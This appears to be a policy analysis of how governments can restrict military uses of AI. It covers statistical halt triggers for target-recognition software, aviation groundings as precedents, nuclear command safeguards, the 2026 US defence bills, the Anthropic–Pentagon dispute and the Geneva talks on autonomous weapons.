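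Nuclear specialists have a harder time judging the risk because they have no accidental launches to learn from. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates from 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions. The median specialist saw a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median forecaster 1 per cent. Both figures cover every cause of nuclear war. Since two well-informed groups differ fivefold on the total, an expert's estimate of AI's share of the risk should have wide error bars.

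Specialists are more useful than the public for identifying where a failure might occur. Members of the public surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues were most uneasy about machines that kill without human intervention. Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, is more worried about AI that shapes what commanders believe during a crisis. A policy based only on public unease could therefore ban a weapon that nobody has built while leaving the software in a warning centre unrestricted.

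Specialists can also draw attention to dangers that are not dramatic enough to attract it on their own. The laboratory directors did this for the SRAM-A missile in 1990, and retired British generals helped turn opinion against cluster munitions. Both groups made a specific request and were known for their expertise.

### Congress after the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab had most features of a focusing event. Most of the dead were children, satellite images let outsiders examine the site, and the press reported a likely cause within weeks.

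The process then stalled because the Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November. Without them, legislators could not establish whether the main problem was a neglected database, commanders who overrode warnings or the speed of AI-assisted targeting.

Congress had a chance to act because it writes a defence bill every year. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate versions as, in many ways, attempts to check the Pentagon's power after a year of disputes that included concerns about the Iran war. The Senate's version contained more than a dozen provisions on AI. It would also have allowed the government to create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the same Senate committee was trying both to supervise the technology more closely and to speed its adoption.

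According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI's help. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to add safeguards to the bill. None of the proposals had become law by 8 December, when negotiators released a text.

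It is hard to tell how much of this the strike caused. Congress would have passed a defence bill in any case, and concern about military AI was already growing. Comparing drafts written before and after 28 February would give better evidence, as would checking whether the sponsors of each provision cited the school when they defended it.

The response also fits the reported cause poorly. The main proposals deal with testing AI, logging its output and reporting its failures, but the best-supported explanation of the strike is an outdated database entry. A law passed in response to Minab could therefore still allow a commander to attack a building that nobody had looked at for years. The proposed measures may be worthwhile anyway, and better logs would help investigate the next mistaken strike.

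### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to restrict a use before any failure occurs. Anthropic, Claude's developer, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 but would not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

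Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI models are "not reliable enough" to run them. The company offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a contractor could not dictate how the armed forces lawfully used what they had bought. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon. After the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its business with defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the terms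 preserved human responsibility for the use of force.

Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the company's challenge.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and it was giving up business to say so, which makes its warning more credible than a sales claim. But Amodei's statement gave no failure rate for any weapon, so nobody could compare the rate with a tolerable limit or tell what evidence would change the company's mind. A democratic government also has good reason not to want a private company setting military policy. The government could have accepted that principle and still tested the model in response to the warning.

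The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little when a competitor is ready to sign. Public sympathy would not have quickly changed that. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 American adults taken two days before the deadline, reported bipartisan demand for human control of AI, but a few officials could make the decision without a vote.

The lasting damage may be that suppliers disclose fewer problems. If they conclude that the government will punish them for publicly calling a model unreliable, they have a strong reason to withhold the next warning. The harm would be smaller if suppliers could still warn testers confidentially and the testers were free to act.

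### When reactions are a poor guide

A vivid failure can lead officials to restrict the wrong thing. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets a month, and the database entries for 20 of them are out of date. After one of those 20 targets turns out to be a school, the government switches off the targeting software. Analysts working by hand now strike 300 targets a month from the same database, and about six of those targets have outdated entries. If the government had instead required a recent image of every target, and reviewers had caught nine errors in ten, only two of the original 1,000 strikes would have been mistaken.

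A quick halt after a failure may be right while investigators look for the cause, particularly if the software is easy to do without. Treating the first explanation as final is a mistake. Public anger is good evidence that people care about a harm, but weak evidence of which part of the system caused it.

Policy based on news coverage will also neglect failures the public doesn't hear about. Suppose a targeting system and a warning system each have ten serious failures a year, and outsiders learn of eight targeting failures but only one warning failure. Legislators who judge by what they hear will think the targeting system is eight times as dangerous. The gap in attention may be even wider, because a mistaken strike has identifiable victims and a dismissed false alarm leaves only a log entry. Legislators can partly correct for this by requesting failure counts for the systems they hear least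 about.

Waiting for public pressure also means waiting for someone to be hurt. Societies have often accepted this, and many building codes and aviation rules followed disasters. Accidents have exposed dangers that no engineer had imagined and overcome resistance from people who found the existing arrangements convenient, which written warnings rarely do. Learning from accidents may be tolerable for a weapon that makes small, recoverable mistakes, if commanders limit its use and investigators publish their findings.

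Waiting for a disaster to create pressure for reform is not tolerable in nuclear command, where a single failure could kill millions of people and might destroy the institutions that would have learned from it. Near misses have to create that pressure instead. This is difficult when the people who know about them cannot speak publicly, so at least some legislators and independent specialists need access to the classified record and the authority to demand a response.

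## Matching the restriction to the evidence

Governments that decide how to respond only after a failure tend to act late and sometimes restrict the wrong thing. They can reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on triggers, which are findings that bring a restriction into force. Fair triggers are easier to agree on before anyone knows whose programme they will stop.

### A procedure for choosing a restriction

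1. Describe the use precisely. "AI in targeting" is too broad to test. "The current version of the software that marks vehicles for drone operators, over open desert by day" is specific enough.
2. Identify the worst credible failure, meaning the worst result that known faults and human errors could plausibly produce together, and ask how much of it people could undo. Commanders can stand bombers down, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile.
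3. Set the standard of proof by comparing the harm of restricting wrongly with the harm of carrying on wrongly.
4. Choose the narrowest restriction that would remove the risk.
5. Write down the trigger, who must act on it and how soon, and what evidence would lift the restriction.

A narrow restriction does less harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but it can be too narrow. The 2003 standby order for Patriot launchers left the automatic mode on. Officials can check for this problem by asking whether the original failure could still happen under the new rule. They cannot do that until they know the cause, so the first halt may have to be broad and then be narrowed as investigators rule causes out.

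The person who imposes the restriction when the trigger is met should not depend on the programme for a budget or a promotion. It also helps if the restriction takes effect unless a named senior official signs a waiver that gives reasons and expires on a set date. The Pentagon's 2017 policy on cluster munitions set no end date, so commanders could keep the old stocks indefinitely.

The evidence for lifting a restriction should address the failure that prompted it. Engineers would normally have to explain the failure, fix it, and show that the fixed system handles the case that went wrong. Without such a condition, a restriction may end because people have lost interest, or last for years after the fault has been fixed.

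The table applies the procedure to three uses. The standards of proof are illustrative.

| | Software that marks vehicles for a drone operator | AI that filters missile warnings | AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | A strike on civilians | Leaders launch on a false warning | A launch that no leader ordered |
| Can people undo it? | Until the weapon is fired | Until the launch | No |
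| Standard of proof | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | Below what any test could rule out |
| Narrowest adequate restriction | No use in the conditions where it fails | No irreversible step without separate radar and satellite confirmation | A ban |
| Trigger | A set number of misidentifications | One false warning that passes every automatic check | None, because the ban applies from the start |
| Evidence to lift it | A fix and a new series of trials | A known cause, a fix and realistic drills | None that testing could supply |

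### How aviation grounds aircraft

Aviation authorities already ground whole fleets on incomplete evidence and later return them to service with conditions. Two recent cases show how this approach can work and how it can fail.

The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023 one crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. A week later the US armed forces grounded their fleet of about 400. Early evidence pointed to a failed part, but nobody knew why it had failed. They grounded the fleet because other Ospreys might have had the same weakness.

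Flights resumed in March 2024 with extra gearbox maintenance and new procedures. On many flights, crews also had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. Investigators later blamed a broken gear in a rotor gearbox and the pilot's decision to keep flying after repeated warnings of metal chips in the oil. The 30-minute limit gave a crew that heeded the warnings a better chance of landing in time, though it could not stop a gear from cracking.

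In November 2024 another Osprey had gearbox trouble in New Mexico and landed without injuries. The armed forces paused flights again, this time because of a near miss. When flights resumed in December, aircraft with newer gearboxes faced tighter limits than those whose gearboxes had flown for many hours. This restriction was narrower than the first grounding because engineers had learned which aircraft carried more risk. But the second incident also suggests that the armed forces lifted the first grounding on weak evidence, since they knew which part had broken but did not fully understand why.

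Regulators were much slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and reminded pilots how to switch off the system that was moving the nose. This made the pilots the main safeguard, and they would have to act while several alarms were going off.

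In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the fix to arrive before another crash. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded its fleet the next day and Europe the day after, but the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, when satellite tracking and wreckage linked the crash to the earlier one.

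The FAA had an estimate of future crashes but had not decided in advance what number would require a grounding. A trigger tied to predicted crashes might have grounded the aircraft in December. Grounding a few hundred aircraft would have cost airlines money, but they had other planes to fly.

The conditions for lifting the grounding were much better, because each dealt with a known part of the failure. In November 2020 the FAA approved software that compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to change some wiring, check each aircraft and train pilots in a simulator.

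Congress may soon enact an even narrower restriction. Section 238 of the defence bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives released in December 2026 would bar trainees from operating the T-7, a new training jet, "pending testing and corrective actions". The heading alone specifies the aircraft, who is covered and what must happen before the restriction is lifted. An AI rule could be just as specific. For example, it could bar newly trained crews from using a targeting model until testers had measured how many of the model's errors such crews catch.

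Grounding is harder in a war, when a force may have no spare aircraft or software. Aviation investigators also have wreckage, flight recorders and a count of flights to work from, and a secret AI programme may have no equivalent. Still, the Osprey cases show that armed forces will stop using equipment they value before they fully understand a fault.

### A trigger for target recognition

When failures are fairly common and easy to check, a statistical test can determine when to impose a restriction. In 1943 the US Navy wanted to waste less ammunition on tests whose result was obvious long before the end. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, devised a test that lets inspectors look at the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The government restricted access to the method until 1945 because it was useful for inspecting weapons.

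Suppose a drone's software marks vehicles as missile launchers. Officials can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of the vehicles it marks but consider 5 per cent unacceptable. They accept a 5 per cent risk of halting software with the lower error rate and the same risk of clearing software with the higher one.

After n uses and d failures, they calculate how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the tolerable one:

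L = (0.05/0.01)ᵈ × (0.95/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

Each failure multiplies L by 5, and each correct identification multiplies it by about 0.96. Officials halt the software if L reaches 19 (0.95/0.05). They clear it if L falls to 1/19, and otherwise they keep counting.

| Failures so far | Halt if they all came within the first | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 72 uses |
| 1 | Never | 112 uses |
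| 2 | 8 uses | 152 uses |
| 3 | 48 uses | 192 uses |
| 4 | 88 uses | 232 uses |

The limits apply to all uses since the start of the test, so two failures close together, at uses 60 and 65, would not trigger a halt. The test takes about 107 uses on average if the true error rate is 1 per cent, and about 64 if it is 5 per cent. A fixed-length test with the same error risks would always take 181 uses.

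A threshold of 19 suits officials who begin with no strong view of the software. If they instead begin with a 5 per cent suspicion that the error rate is 5 per cent, and would halt use once that suspicion reached 20 per cent, the odds must rise from 1:19 to 1:4. They should therefore halt when L reaches 4.75. One failure in the first two uses would be enough, or two in the first 42. The boundaries should depend on the harm each mistake would do rather than on a default of 5 per cent.

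This trigger works for target recognition because people can check a vehicle the system has marked against a better image, and a busy unit may use the system 72 times in a few days. During the test, an operator should confirm each target with independent information before anyone fires, so that a labelling error does not lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. Analysts should take the count from automatic logs.

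Each use counted must also be a separate case, and officials need a new count for each set of conditions and each new model. They must test for missed detections separately.

Cleared software still needs monitoring, because the enemy may change its camouflage the next week. Officials can start a new count after each clearance, but each count carries up to about a 5 per cent risk of wrongly halting good software. Over ten counts, the risk of at least one wrongful halt rises to as much as about 40 per cent. That is acceptable if a halt means a week of checks, but it is a reason to use stricter boundaries if a halt means losing the system for a year. One very serious error, such as a strike on a school, should bring a halt regardless of the count.

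### Why the same trigger fails for nuclear launch

Suppose officials used Saltini and Pan's limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years as the tolerable rate, and five times that as the unacceptable rate. With the same error risks, the command system would have to run for about 7.4 million years without an accidental launch before the test cleared it. One accidental launch would raise L only to 5, which is too low to trigger a halt, so the system would keep running until a second.

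The method would not work even if the gap between the rates were wider. If officials wanted only to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, clearing a system would still take about 2,900 years, and the evidence needed to justify a halt would still be a nuclear launch.

Triggers for restricting AI in nuclear command therefore have to be events that come well before a launch. One false warning that passes every automatic check could justify removing the software from the warning process until engineers explain the error. So could the discovery that two supposedly separate safeguards depend on the same model. Neither trigger requires estimating the yearly risk of war.

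Officials can apply Wald's test to drills that mix simulated attacks with false alarms, counting a failure each time a crew mistakes a false alarm for a real attack. With the rates from the drone example, 72 false alarms without a mistake would clear the crews and their screens for continued use. At two false alarms a week, that would take about eight months. The result would apply only to alarms like those in the drills, but it would measure a safeguard that the whole command system relies on.

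### Three policies for nuclear command

Governments have three main ways to limit AI in nuclear command. They can ban AI from launch decisions, set limits for each function, or require the whole system to meet a performance standard.

| Policy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI launch decisions | Software ordering a launch | A leader launching on false information from software | None about failure rates |
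| Limits by function | Specified uses in warning, planning or communications | Uses that the rules do not foresee | Knowledge of how information flows through the system |
| Performance standard | In principle, any route to an accidental launch | Any route that the risk model omits | A credible estimate of a very low probability |

A ban on AI launch authority is the easiest restriction to justify. No test could show that such authority was safe enough, and nuclear states say they want humans to decide, so they would lose little by accepting a ban. The possible exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and wants an automatic means of retaliation. It could instead arrange for surviving officers to take over, which would preserve its ability to retaliate without relying on a model to recognise an attack.

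The word "decision" weakens the ban, because a president who approves a computer's recommendation has still decided. Limits by function can cover the steps that lead to the recommendation. A state might let AI schedule maintenance freely, allow it to flag possible missiles only alongside the original sensor readings, and forbid it to combine all sensor data into a single assessment. Officials can check compliance by tracing what reaches each officer's screen. But someone has to keep the rules current, because a program introduced to summarise messages may gradually become a commander's main source of information.

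A performance standard covers everything in theory and lets engineers choose the best design. But nobody can show in practice that a system meets the required number, and people could use a favourable estimate to argue for removing a safeguard that works.

The evidence favours banning AI from making launch decisions, limiting its use in warning and planning, and using a risk model to help decide where those limits should go.

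### The American bills of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House had sought a similar prohibition in 2023. The Republican majority accepted the committee's text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still help choose targets.

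Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act comes closer to restricting AI by function. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions, including decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover early warning. But the bill would require only that a human remain somewhere in the chain, and a human who merely relays a computer's conclusion would arguably meet that requirement.

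The same bill contains several good triggers for restricting conventional weapons. A weapon that could not complete an attack within its set time, area and targets would have to stop until an operator and a commander had assessed what was deficient and recommended changes. An uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link would not be allowed to choose new targets. Supervised defences against incoming missiles would normally be exempt from the senior review, but not if they covered a densely populated area, where the chance of hitting an airliner or a home is greater.

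Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon's test office to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before it enters service. The office would have to confirm that the weapon meets the Pentagon's reliability standards, with new tests after any significant software update or change in surroundings. It would have 18 months to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. The bill has no nuclear clause.

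Kelly's bill would also regularly test operators on identifying targets by hand, which would make later restrictions easier to impose. The bill's incident repository would include cases where a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Kelly amended the defence bill to include a provision on human authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association also reports that the committee's text includes substantial parts of his proposal.

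None of these bills sets a maximum failure rate. That is sensible for a law covering many kinds of weapon, as long as officials set a rate for each kind. Otherwise the test office, which has far fewer staff than it had in early 2025, would have to certify weapons as "reliable" without a definition of the term.

The nuclear clause was approved in June but was not law on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text. Negotiators can drop or rewrite the clause at this stage, so it may not appear in the final Act. Until a ban becomes law, Congress's firmest statement is its 2024 policy on human action in nuclear decisions, which a later administration could interpret more loosely than a ban.

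### What Washington and Beijing have promised

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made their governments' first joint statement on human control of nuclear decisions in Lima on 16 November 2024. The statement did not define human control, provide for inspections or set consequences for violations.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on major military actions. The agreement could cover far more than nuclear launch. But this is one official's description, and in it he did not say whether a human must check the software's information or merely approve its advice.

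Both promises are still useful. A Chinese or American officer who opposes handing a launch decision to software can now point to a commitment by their head of state. Diplomats can also build on the promises by making them more specific.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such a safeguard would give officers a rule to follow during an alarm, for example that nobody may recommend a launch until two teams have examined separate sensor data. Two governments could adopt the same rule without showing each other any software.

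### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have involved far more countries but have also produced no binding limit. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

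The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker during the last night. Supporters of a treaty began with a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on 21 November, they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which dropped the commitment to a binding result. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

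The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The critics have the stronger case for the next two years, because the states that weakened the mandate can also block whatever the experts write.

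The decision sets no reliability condition. The expert group's working drafts from 2024 and 2025 covered realistic testing, reliability, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, but none set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials. The experts could instead require each state to set its own maximum failure rate for each weapon before using it, test again after major updates, and suspend a weapon that fails. States could agree to those duties without agreeing on a common rate or revealing their own.

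Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did that. A treaty made this way could be stronger because Russia and the United States could not veto its wording, but neither would have to join.

### If rivals do not comply

The most common objection to all these limits is that a government that accepts them will lose to one that does not. How much this objection matters depends on whether the restriction protects the state that adopts it.

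A rule against launching on an AI warning alone mainly protects a state from its own false alarms, which are no less dangerous when a rival is reckless. Suppose AI launch authority would add 5 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of nuclear war, while giving it up when a rival keeps it would add 1 in 100,000 by tempting the rival to attack. If the two wars would be equally bad, the state should give up AI launch authority even if it is certain that the rival will not.

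The objection is stronger for conventional weapons. A ship that waits for an operator to approve each shot may sink if a hundred drones attack at once. A narrow restriction works better in this case than a general promise of restraint. A navy could allow automatic fire at incoming drones over open water and forbid it near airports and shipping lanes. It would keep the capability it needs most and give up the uses in which a mistake would kill the most bystanders.

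A government can also make a restriction conditional, so that it lapses if a rival gains a specified military advantage from ignoring it. The condition should require evidence of that advantage, not just a rumour about a rival's new weapon.

### If nobody can verify compliance

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is right that inspectors could not verify limits on software whose code they cannot see, but its argument is less convincing for procedures. Visiting officers could watch an exercise in which two people compare separate sensor displays before passing on a warning. This would show that the procedure existed and that crews had practised it, though not that they would follow it in a crisis.

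Leaks can also expose violations. If defectors, intercepted messages and careless officials together gave a 20 per cent chance each year of exposing a violation, the chance over five years would be 67 per cent. That might deter a state that valued its reputation, but the 20 per cent chance in the first year would be far too low if a single year of cheating could decide a war.

Some useful agreements need little verification. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain and improve their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. They also promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither had much to gain by breaking these promises, because each wanted the other to recognise a false alarm. The United States and China could similarly agree to report AI malfunctions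 that might look like preparations for an attack. An enemy could send a false notice to hide a real attack, so officers who receive a notice should check their sensors rather than ignore them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. A government should therefore not let its survival depend on another state's promise to restrict AI if it cannot check compliance. It can still restrict its own systems, where its inspectors can read the code, interview the crews and switch the software off.
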